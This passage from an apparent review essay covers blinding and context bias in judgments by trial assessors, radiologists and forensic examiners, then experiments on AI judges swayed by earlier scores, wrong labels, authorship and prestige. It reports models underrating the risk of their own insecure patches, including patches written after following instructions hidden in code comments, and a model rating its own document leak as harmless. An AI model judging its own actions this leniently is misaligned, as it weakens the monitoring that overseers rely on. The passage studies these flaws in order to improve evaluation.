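Scoring the same patients twice avoids nearly all of these problems and is much closer to a paired test, but the pairing is imperfect because the two scores usually come from different people, who may also work from different material. In two trials of wrinkle fillers in the 2013 review, blinded assessors looked at photographs while the treating investigator inspected the patient's face. Any detail missing from the photographs adds random error to the blinded verdicts, which pulls the odds ratio toward 1 when the verdicts are yes-or-no. The unblinded result would then look exaggerated even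 if the unblinded assessor had no bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked for five such differences and saw no clear influence on their results, but their subgroups were small.

Trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors are also unusual. Of the 21 in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had clearly subjective outcomes. Someone who has just operated on a patient probably has a stronger stake in the result than a typical assessor.

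There is good evidence of bias in judgment-based scores. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) rate the certainty of that evidence as high and estimate the ratio at 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93). The usual size of the bias is less certain. The MetaBLIND interval excludes an average exaggeration of 36% in the trials it covers but allows one of up to 14%, the figure Pitre and colleagues found within trials. For ordinary trials, the best guess seems to be an average closer to 14% than to 36%, with much larger effects where the assessor cares about the result.

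### How often blinding happens, and how it fails

Assessors are among the easiest people in a trial to blind. Staff can cover every possible incision site with the same large dressing, or send photographs to someone who has never met the patient. Hróbjartsson and colleagues blinded themselves in a similar way. They scored trials for possible confounders using copies of the published reports with the comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out.

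In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) examined 125 trials from leading medical journals in which some of the people involved knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinding the assessor, and 51% didn't say whether they had. The rate varied little with the type of outcome but greatly with the type of assessor. Trials reported blinding 71% of the time when the assessor was independent and 24% of the time when the assessor was a carer or physician.

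Blinding can also fail. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, cite analyses suggesting that it succeeds in perhaps fewer than half of the blinded trials in prominent journals. Even with labels removed, side effects can reveal who is taking the drug, and the material being judged can reveal the treatment, as when an X-ray shows the ceramic used only in the experimental operation.

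The usual way to test whether blinding worked is to ask people at the end of a trial which treatment they think a patient received. But someone who saw a patient recover may guess "the new drug" for that reason alone, so a correct guess doesn't show that the blinding failed. The 2010 version of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials, dropped its recommendation to run such tests.

### What hiding the context costs

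Trial assessors lose nothing by not knowing the treatment, because they only have to describe the patient's condition. But for radiologists, a patient's age, symptoms and medical history are evidence about what a shadow on an X-ray is likely to be, and may also tell them where to look. Boone describes this dilemma in a systematic review of bias in imaging research. Researchers generally withhold earlier test results from the people who read images in a study, but radiologists have those results in daily practice, so a blinded study may measure a skill they don't use there.

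Diagnostic tests are commonly read with clinical information, but Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, said it was uncertain whether this made the readings more or less accurate. Later research has not settled the question for imaging. Some studies suggest that knowing a patient's history helps radiologists, while others find that it biases them and leads to more false positives (Health Imaging, *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*).

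*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* explains that even a rise in accuracy can be misleading, because whoever receives the report may count the patient's history twice.

Suppose half of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. The referring doctor's impression is right for 80% of the patients who have it and 80% of those who don't. A radiologist who reads the X-ray without knowing that impression is right for 75%, and the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. A second radiologist reads the doctor's note first and always agrees with it. The second radiologist's reports are right 80% of the time, so a simple comparison of accuracy suggests that radiologists should see the note.

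But the referring doctor already had that impression and learns nothing from having it repeated. The blind report is more useful. It matches the doctor's impression for 65% of patients, and the shared diagnosis is right for 92% of them. For the other 35%, the doctor's impression is right only 57% of the time, so the doctor knows further tests are worthwhile.

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* proposes a fairer comparison, which combines the patient's history with either a blind reading or a reading informed by that history, and tests which combination is more accurate. The combination with the informed reading is more accurate if the history helps the radiologist see something that a blind reading would miss, and less accurate if the radiologist mostly repeats the history.

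In double reading, two radiologists examine the same screening mammogram, and the second may or may not know the first's opinion. They will disagree more often if they read independently. The extra disagreements make more work for whoever settles them, but also identify the images that most need another look.

Forensic examiners have also argued that more context makes their decisions more accurate. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, describe a reply by Bill Thompson, who modeled how forensic decisions affect verdicts. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase markedly if an examiner begins to accept weaker similarities as a match after hearing something irrelevant to the comparison, such as how horrific the crime was.

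In the model, small changes in the threshold had large effects on accuracy. An error rate measured in a laboratory exercise may therefore not apply to real cases, where examiners have different expectations. The Houston Forensic Science Center deals with this by slipping fake evidence with known answers into its ordinary work, so that examiners don't realize they are being tested.

### Sequential unmasking

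Linear sequential unmasking is a compromise between hiding context and showing all of it at once. Examiners still get the context that matters to their task, but only after they have studied the evidence itself. For a fingerprint comparison, the procedure goes like this:

1. The laboratory removes information that the comparison does not require, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and documents its features.
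3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. Any other relevant information follows in a planned order.

The order of the second and third steps prevents circular reasoning. A print from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find its features in the smudges. Dror recommends the same order for other evidence. Jurors should listen to an unclear recording before reading its transcript, and someone watching security footage should be asked whether they recognize anyone, not whether they recognize a named suspect.

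An expanded version of the method, LSU-E, uses three criteria to order the information. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, explain them:

- **Biasing power:** the least biasing information comes first. A pathologist examines the body before reading the dead person's medical history.
- **Objectivity:** more objective information comes before less objective information, so a video of an event precedes an eyewitness's account of it.
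- **Relevance:** the information most relevant to the question comes first.

These criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse, given a video of the police interview, a word-for-word transcript and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript first and then watch the video, while sixteen would do the reverse. Both groups would read the suspect's statement last. The video is the more objective record, but it also shows the child's emotions, which some of the psychologists feared would sway them. Otgaar and colleagues favor starting with the video, citing research in which people found sad children more credible, with an equal effect in transcripts, audio and video.

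The evidence that sequential unmasking improves decisions is mostly indirect. Handwriting experts who hear that a suspect has confessed are more likely to attribute a signature to that suspect. Dror cites experiments in which fingerprint experts reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the background information changed, and reports that such experts learn of a suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time. He also argues that being aware of a bias does not stop it and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. This is a reason to control what examiners see instead of warning them about bias.

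These findings show that the problem exists, but not that sequential unmasking solves it. A direct test would randomly assign examiners to work with or without sequential unmasking on cases with known answers, like the fake evidence in Houston, and count both false matches and missed matches.

Such a test would also have to check for a possible side effect, that writing down a judgment makes it harder to abandon. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Their final verdicts tended to match their tentative ones. People who lean one way early may have good reasons to keep their opinion. But if writing it down makes them less willing to change it, an examiner who misreads a smudged print may hold on to the mistake when later evidence should correct it.

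Recording an examiner's first judgment lets others see when the examiner changed position and which information came just before the change, whether or not it improves the final decision. This isn't possible when the examiner sees everything at once.

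## Controlled experiments with earlier scores and labels

In an AI pipeline, an earlier score or label may end up in the next judge's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how this affects the next judge, using random scores on short texts and wrong labels on items from a working business system.

### A random earlier score

The texts were answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to write one "competent but not exceptional" answer per task, and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

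Each judge worked under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, answer and rubric. In the second, it also saw a note saying that the answer was a revision. In the third, the note also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below 4. The prior scores were all failing because the experiment imitates a workflow in which passing work is not reviewed again.

Every judge graded every answer 100 times under each condition at each of four temperatures. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The repetitions measure precisely how a judge grades these 20 answers, but not how it would grade others, so Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the tasks instead of the calls. The table compares the longer note with no note.

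| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
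| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Five of the eight judges clearly became harsher. The intervals for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B barely exclude zero, and Llama-3.1-8B shows no clear change in either column. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had the largest average drop but by far the widest interval, so its reaction must have varied widely across tasks. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Among the three Llama models, the smallest changed most and the middle one least.

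The average drop also varied by type of task. It was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions.

A score near 5 has more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a drop without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with the 60 combinations of judge and task in which the average score without the note was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the upper limit of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

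### From a lower score to a rejection

The effect on decisions depends on how many submissions sit just above the pass mark. Suppose a judge gives 30 of 100 answers a score of 4.1 and the other 70 a score of 4.8. If every score falls by 0.2, the average falls by only 4% of the scale, but 30 answers that would have passed now fail. If all 100 answers had scored 4.8, the same drop would have changed no decisions.

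This is why the changes in average score and acceptance rate in the table don't match. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell by less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly twice as much. The same mismatch appears between two tasks graded by GPT-4.1. Its average score for a piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36, which was still above the pass mark. Its average for a summary fell less, from 4.25 to 3.82, but ended below the pass mark.

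Conversely, a favorable anchor could lift many submissions from just below the pass mark to just above it. If a safety test reports only the share of outputs that passed, a small shift in the judge's scores could change the result a lot. These figures are for a single review, but some work has to pass several.

### Whether the number matters or only its presence

Before a language model writes a word or digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined these probabilities for GPT-4.1's grade for the piece of creative writing. Without the note, the first digit of the score had a 93% chance of being "5" and a 7% chance of being "4". With the note, the chance of "4" was almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the note matters far more than the number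 in it.

The evidence for this is weak. The task was chosen because it showed a strong effect, and the finding concerns only the first digit of the score. GPT-4.1's average of 4.36 shows that it was using decimals, and the first digit can't distinguish a 4.2 from a 4.6. A probability already near 100% also has little room to rise, so a flat response across the four earlier scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

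The result also replicated poorly. The effect was weak in Llama-3.2-3B, with a score drop of 0.12 and little change in the digit probabilities. The note barely affected the two larger Llama models, so the number in it would not be expected to affect them either.

For the summary, the number clearly did affect GPT-4.1's grade, which rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. A straight line fitted to those results gives a grade of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and about 4.2, close to the grade without the note, after a 3.9. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the metadata flattened that line, but the average drop remained. So GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the number on one task and reacted mainly to the note on another, and two tasks are too few to say which is more typical.

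Some of the effect may come from something other than the score. On the creative writing task, the words "this is a revision" alone lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.80, nearly a third of the total drop. The attempt number given with the score could also matter, since a fourth attempt suggests repeated failure. To separate these influences, Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest a control prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score.

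It is also unclear how much weight the score deserved. A judge who reads that the answer is a revision could reasonably assume the score was for the previous draft. A low score for that draft is weak evidence about the new version, even if the earlier reviewer was competent.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The second experiment used 441 items from a system that screens messaging campaigns. People had labeled the items as compliant, drifting or prohibited, so judgments could be checked against human labels. The system's own classifier, a Llama-3-8B model, had matched those labels only 49.7% of the time. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave the items to GPT-4.1 for a second judgment.

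The classifier had mislabeled 222 items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's label. A note that mentioned a revision without giving the label made almost no difference, with 23.0% corrected. For the 219 items that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the suggested wrong label on 17 (10.2%).

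This resembles diagnostic momentum. The effect was much smaller than among the students in Meyer and colleagues' mannequin trial, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

The two models also shared many errors even when GPT-4.1 could not see the classifier's label. It repeated 66% of the classifier's mistakes without the label and 82% with it. Hiding the label therefore protected some corrections but left GPT-4.1 far from an independent check.

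These results show that wrong labels do harm, but not that hiding all labels would make GPT-4.1 more accurate. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 215 of 441 items (48 that the classifier got wrong and 167 that it got right), slightly fewer than the classifier's 219. The classifier's label was about as informative as GPT-4.1's own verdict, so a judge given this information would be right to give the label considerable weight. In practice, about half the labels would be correct, and some of those might help GPT-4.1 avoid mistakes. The experiment never showed it a correct earlier label, so the net effect of hiding all labels is unknown.

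A better argument for blinding is that disagreements show which cases need another look, which is also the argument for having two people read each mammogram independently. GPT-4.1 and the classifier disagreed on 128 of the 441 items when GPT-4.1 worked without labels. Showing GPT-4.1 the label removes some of these disagreements without making the classifier more accurate.

### High anchors and favorable histories

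Every random score in the experiment on the 20 texts was a failing one, so the experiment measured deflation. In safety testing the greater danger is usually inflation, where a favorable earlier score leads a judge to pass bad work. High anchors may not have the opposite effect of low ones.

GPT-4.1's results on the two tasks suggest different effects for a high earlier score. It might also lower the grade if any mention of a revision makes a judge more critical, but it should raise the grade if the judge follows the number, as it did with the summary. Extending the straight line to an earlier score of 5 gives a grade of about 4.5, a quarter of a point above the grade without the note. That estimate goes beyond the range of the experiment and rests on one summary, so a high earlier score still needs to be tested.

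The compliance data include some favorable anchors. Of the 219 items given a randomly chosen wrong label, 100 were prohibited messages, so any wrong label made them look more acceptable than they were. The other 119 were "drifting" messages, which could get either a milder or a harsher label. The 10.2% figure combines both groups, so it can't show whether lenient labels were more persuasive than harsh ones.

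#### Telling the judge that an answer has improved

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested a favorable-sounding frame: telling judges that an answer had been refined. They call the resulting change in score refinement-aware bias. Six judges scored refined answers to 500 questions, once alone and once with the earlier version and the refinement history.

Four of the judges gave higher scores when they saw the history and two gave lower ones. The changes ranged from a 2.2% increase for Claude-3.5 (7.51 to 7.68) to a 5.5% decrease for ChatGPT (5.23 to 4.94). These results don't support the statement in Ye and colleagues' discussion that the judge "consistently scored refined answers higher". The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

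Unlike a label, the history includes the original answer, so a judge can compare the two versions and detect an improvement or a remaining flaw that it would have missed in the refined answer alone. A test that isolated the label's effect would tell the judge that the answer had been improved without showing the original.

#### Reference answers with a score attached

Many judge prompts include a reference answer and its score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied that score from 1 to 5 with five judges, on two benchmarks with human-graded submissions. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, the judges tended to give the submission a similar score. This reference-answer score bias was especially strong in DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models.

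Adding a reference worth the full 5 points had a different effect. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and benchmark, but gave the best or nearly the best agreement with the human graders. The full-mark reference mostly helped the judges, so counting changed scores would wrongly make it look like a serious source of bias. Some of the changes also have little to do with references, since merely writing the possible scores as Roman numerals changed 16% to 34% of the scores on the same benchmarks.

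A full-mark reference probably helps because it shows what a correct answer contains, while a mediocre one shows only one way to lose marks. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) found that four open-weight judges separated correct from wrong answers more clearly when the prompt included the correct answer. The average score rose from 3.91 to 4.90 out of 5 for known-correct answers and fell from 2.32 to 1.60 for known-wrong ones.

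Li and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the score, because each score came with a different reference text. For example, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote the 2-point reference answer to fit the description of a 2. The judges may have been responding to the text, the score, or both. Attaching different scores to the same reference text would isolate the score's effect.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* by Lail and Markham (2026), GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each question and was counted correct only if it gave the best answer the highest score, with no ties. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a scored example of a good answer to another question, and 73.8% with a scored example of a bad one. An example from a different question can't reveal the right answer, so any benefit has to come from how it sets the scale. When Lail and Markham averaged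 eight scores for each answer, the example added almost nothing to accuracy.

Both gains are small, but they suggest that an informative anchor can be useful. They provide little evidence about inflation, because all four answers were scored beside the same example. If it had raised every score by half a point, the ranking and the accuracy would have stayed the same.

#### A run of favorable verdicts

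A judge that grades many submissions in one conversation has its own earlier verdicts in its context. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of earlier verdicts on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a forum comment was appropriate. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. Those verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

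Showing a model a history of earlier verdicts changed its most frequent verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model's answers had varied without any history as on items where it had always given the same answer. Code review was the most affected of the three subjects but the least affected in the experiment on the 20 texts, so it isn't safe to assume that context doesn't affect judgments of code.

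Temkit also reports that, for the same item, the shift after mostly negative verdicts was 1.52 times as large as the shift after mostly positive ones, and that even a balanced history made "no" more likely. If this is right, bad histories lower scores more than good ones raise them.

However, the direction of these shifts is doubtful. By the paper's definition, a negative number after a mostly negative history means that the model moved away from "no", but the text describes it as a move toward "no". A follow-up on code review adds to the doubt, because mostly positive and mostly negative histories both made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to answer "yes" than no history did. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it can't show whether negative histories lower scores more than positive histories raise them.

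Judges can also react to the same context in opposite ways. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate answers with and without a discussion in which six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B barely changed.

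The analysis is based on whether the people were right, not whether the answer agreed with them, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of support. But it shows why a single average for "AI judges" can mislead, since opposite shifts in different judges can cancel out.

#### Testing both directions

There is some evidence that high and low anchors work through the same mechanism. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced how an irrelevant number affects the answer to a multiple-choice question inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The internal connections that carried the influence of low anchors also largely accounted for the influence of high anchors. This makes it more plausible that a judge whose scores can be lowered by an anchor can also have them raised by one, but the models were small and were answering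 numerical questions, not grading work.

It is also unclear whether stronger models are less affected by anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. One found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason before answering, while another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite instructions to ignore the anchor. None of the eight judges in the experiment on the 20 texts is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current judges' scores may shift by different amounts.

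Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a design that would suit judges well. Each question has a known numerical answer, and the anchor is either 1.5 times that answer or the answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes the same number either to a random generator or to a reliable source. In a similar experiment, a judge would grade one submission with an earlier score of 2 and again with an earlier score of 4.8, each attributed once to a random generator and once to a previous reviewer. Comparing these grades with a grade given without an earlier score would show whether a high score raises the grade as much as a low score lowers it. Comparing the two attributions would show whether the judge gives less weight to a score described as random.

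## Controlled experiments that change the stated or implied author

While Kapetanovic and colleagues misled judges about an earlier reviewer's opinion of the work, other researchers have misled them about who produced it. The supposed author may be a person from a particular country, a famous scientist, another AI model or the judge itself. A prompt can name the author, or it can imply that the judge wrote the work by placing it where the judge's own words normally appear.

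### Nationality and agreement

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and health topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for 192,000 assessments in total. In the blind condition, the prompt contained only the topic and the statement. In the other nine, it also attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models along with its home country.

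In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rating model and writing model. Such high agreement is not very surprising, because each statement was a model's answer about which position is right, and models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers.

Agreement fell most when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, changed most, with average agreement falling by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

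The effect depended on the topic. Naming a Chinese author made no visible difference on environmental questions and slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with statements about the war in Gaza. On healthcare, naming an American author lowered agreement, especially for Grok 2. Its agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare was 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

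Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and give lower scores to statements that depart from it. DeepSeek Reasoner's comments fit this explanation. It gave 85% to a statement in favor of Taiwanese independence by "a person" and 0% to the same statement by "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the effect, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its scores, but the differences between topics also support the explanation.

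A judge that worked like this would be answering the wrong question. The model's task was to report how far it agreed with the statement, and whether Taiwan should be independent doesn't depend on who is arguing for it. But the experiment measured agreement, so its results can't show how much a named source would change a grade for accuracy or clarity.

Whether the author was a person or a machine mattered much less. Attribution to an unnamed language model lowered agreement by less than one point in three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini.

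When the prompt named the judge itself as the author, agreement fell in every model except o3-mini. But these labels also named a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", so they can't isolate the effect of self-authorship.

### Work placed in the judge's own turn

A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, some marked as the user's and others as its own. When the model is used as a judge, the submission is usually in a user turn. But if a developer asks a coding agent to review a patch (a set of changes to a program) that the agent has just written, the patch is in one of the agent's own turns.

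Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this matters, using ten models and three arrangements:

- **Baseline:** the work appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rates it there.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears in an earlier turn of the model's own, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and its rating in a single response.

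They also tested the effect of wording alone. In the baseline arrangement, they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Across these versions, a model's average risk ratings for the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. The ratings fell well below that range when the patch instead appeared in the turn of the model that had actually written it.

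The clearest results are for code correctness. The models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark with tests that show whether a patch works, and then rated the patches. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 when every passing patch is rated above every failing one.

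When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. This means it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. A baseline of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that reads code without running it, so the exact figures may not hold for harder sets of patches.

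The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones. If every patch had gained two points, their order would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC. Passing patches presumably had less room to rise, which may account for some of the difference. Whatever the reason, a failing patch that moves from 3 to 8 may now clear the pass mark, so the false pass rate goes up.

GPT-5 could recognize its own faulty code in a new conversation, so ignorance doesn't explain its errors. Ignorance didn't explain the misled students' errors in Meyer and colleagues' mannequin trial either.

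The bias also affected judgments of risk. One test used insecure patches that models had written after following malicious instructions hidden in code comments. In one setting, a judge was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the patch's position implied that the judge had written it. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

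Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently change the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because the conversation then differed more from what the model had actually produced.

#### Why tests on fixed examples miss the effect

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or by other models. Khullar and colleagues also put such examples in the judge's own turn, and the bias was usually much weaker or absent. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

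That comparison is imperfect because it changes both the judge and the author, and Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be less susceptible than GPT-5. Better evidence comes from a grid in which many models rated their own and one another's patches. The bias was concentrated where a model rated its own patch. The effect seems to be strong only when the work appears in the judge's own turn and the judge actually wrote it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own work, though the researchers don't know how.

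Prewritten examples can suggest that models are biased against work that appears to be their own. In a test with essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten models rated an essay as more harmful when it appeared to be their own, and three rated it as less harmful. However, some models still underrated the risk of computer actions that they had not chosen themselves.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to answer "How risky was that?" after each action. The question is simple to add and takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. The agent's answers may look almost perfect on fixed examples, and the developer may set the threshold for blocking an action based on those results. But in use, the agent will be rating its own actions, and more of the dangerous ones will get through.

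### Self-attribution and self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own style, which can raise the grade of its own answers even when nothing shows who wrote them. Self-attribution bias is a change in the grade of the same work depending on whether the judge appears to have written it. A paired test can isolate self-attribution bias by grading identical text with and without that apparent authorship, so style can't explain a difference in grades. Moving the work to a new conversation removes the implied authorship but not the style, so it doesn't prevent self-preference.

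Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives, and a weak judge will sometimes choose its own bad answer by mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), only 10.4% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 evaluation pairs exceeded a control baseline that accounts for a judge's general deficiencies.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied both effects in ten judges. To remove the influence of writing style, they had each model pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences instead of writing its own. The judges then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. This advantage disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections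 and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges. Those two had given at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighboring scores. A more flexible analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

The judges then scored selections of similar quality, each labeled "your own selection" or "another language model". Each label was false half the time. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of which model had actually made the selection. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale but lowered feasibility scores.

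This result is compatible with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that naming the author has little effect. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and the half point they treat as small is 5% of their range. Most likely, a label has a small effect that shows up in an average over many judgments, while the position of the work can have a much larger effect. Labels may also matter more for questions of taste, such as the originality of a story, than for security flaws.

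### Reputation and affiliation in peer review

Most large AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. As AI models begin to review papers too, researchers have tested whether their reviews change when the prompt identifies the author.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, provide the most useful test with recent models. They selected 600 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), covering the full range of human ratings. Five AI reviewers read each paper's title, abstract and introduction and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Each reviewer rated the paper once with no author given and once with each of three invented authors, who ranged from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations.

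Four of the five models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the famous author than for the obscure one. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase. The average difference across the five models is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues report it as 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same prompt and input.

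#### Tests with real universities

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, attached the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities to 252 papers and had nine older models review them. Most comparisons were ties, but when the ratings differed, they usually favored the highly ranked university. On accepted papers, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the paper higher with the highly ranked university's name in 25% of comparisons, and higher with the lower-ranked university's name in 7%. One review included the remark "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

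Whole-number ratings can hide a preference. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same rating for both universities in 94% of comparisons. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the highly ranked university received the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%.

Some of this may be an effect of nationality, because half of the lower-ranked universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the authors' names matched the country. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, avoided this problem by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less famous public universities in the same states. The less famous universities lowered GPT-4o-mini's quality scores by only about 1% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. But the test used only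 ten papers, all from a leading journal, and an author's reputation might matter more for weaker papers.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models and found no effect of affiliation on their scores or their detection of planted errors. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers are fair, because a model that barely responds to a paper's quality may not respond to its author either. The two models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

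It is also unclear whether naming authors raises or lowers scores overall. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a prestigious source raised scores by an average of 0.25 points and an obscure one lowered them by 0.72, so the average score of a mixed group of papers would fall. Howell and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often across all the invented authors than when it saw no author. The overall rejection rate was 6.7%.

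#### Papers that declare the use of AI

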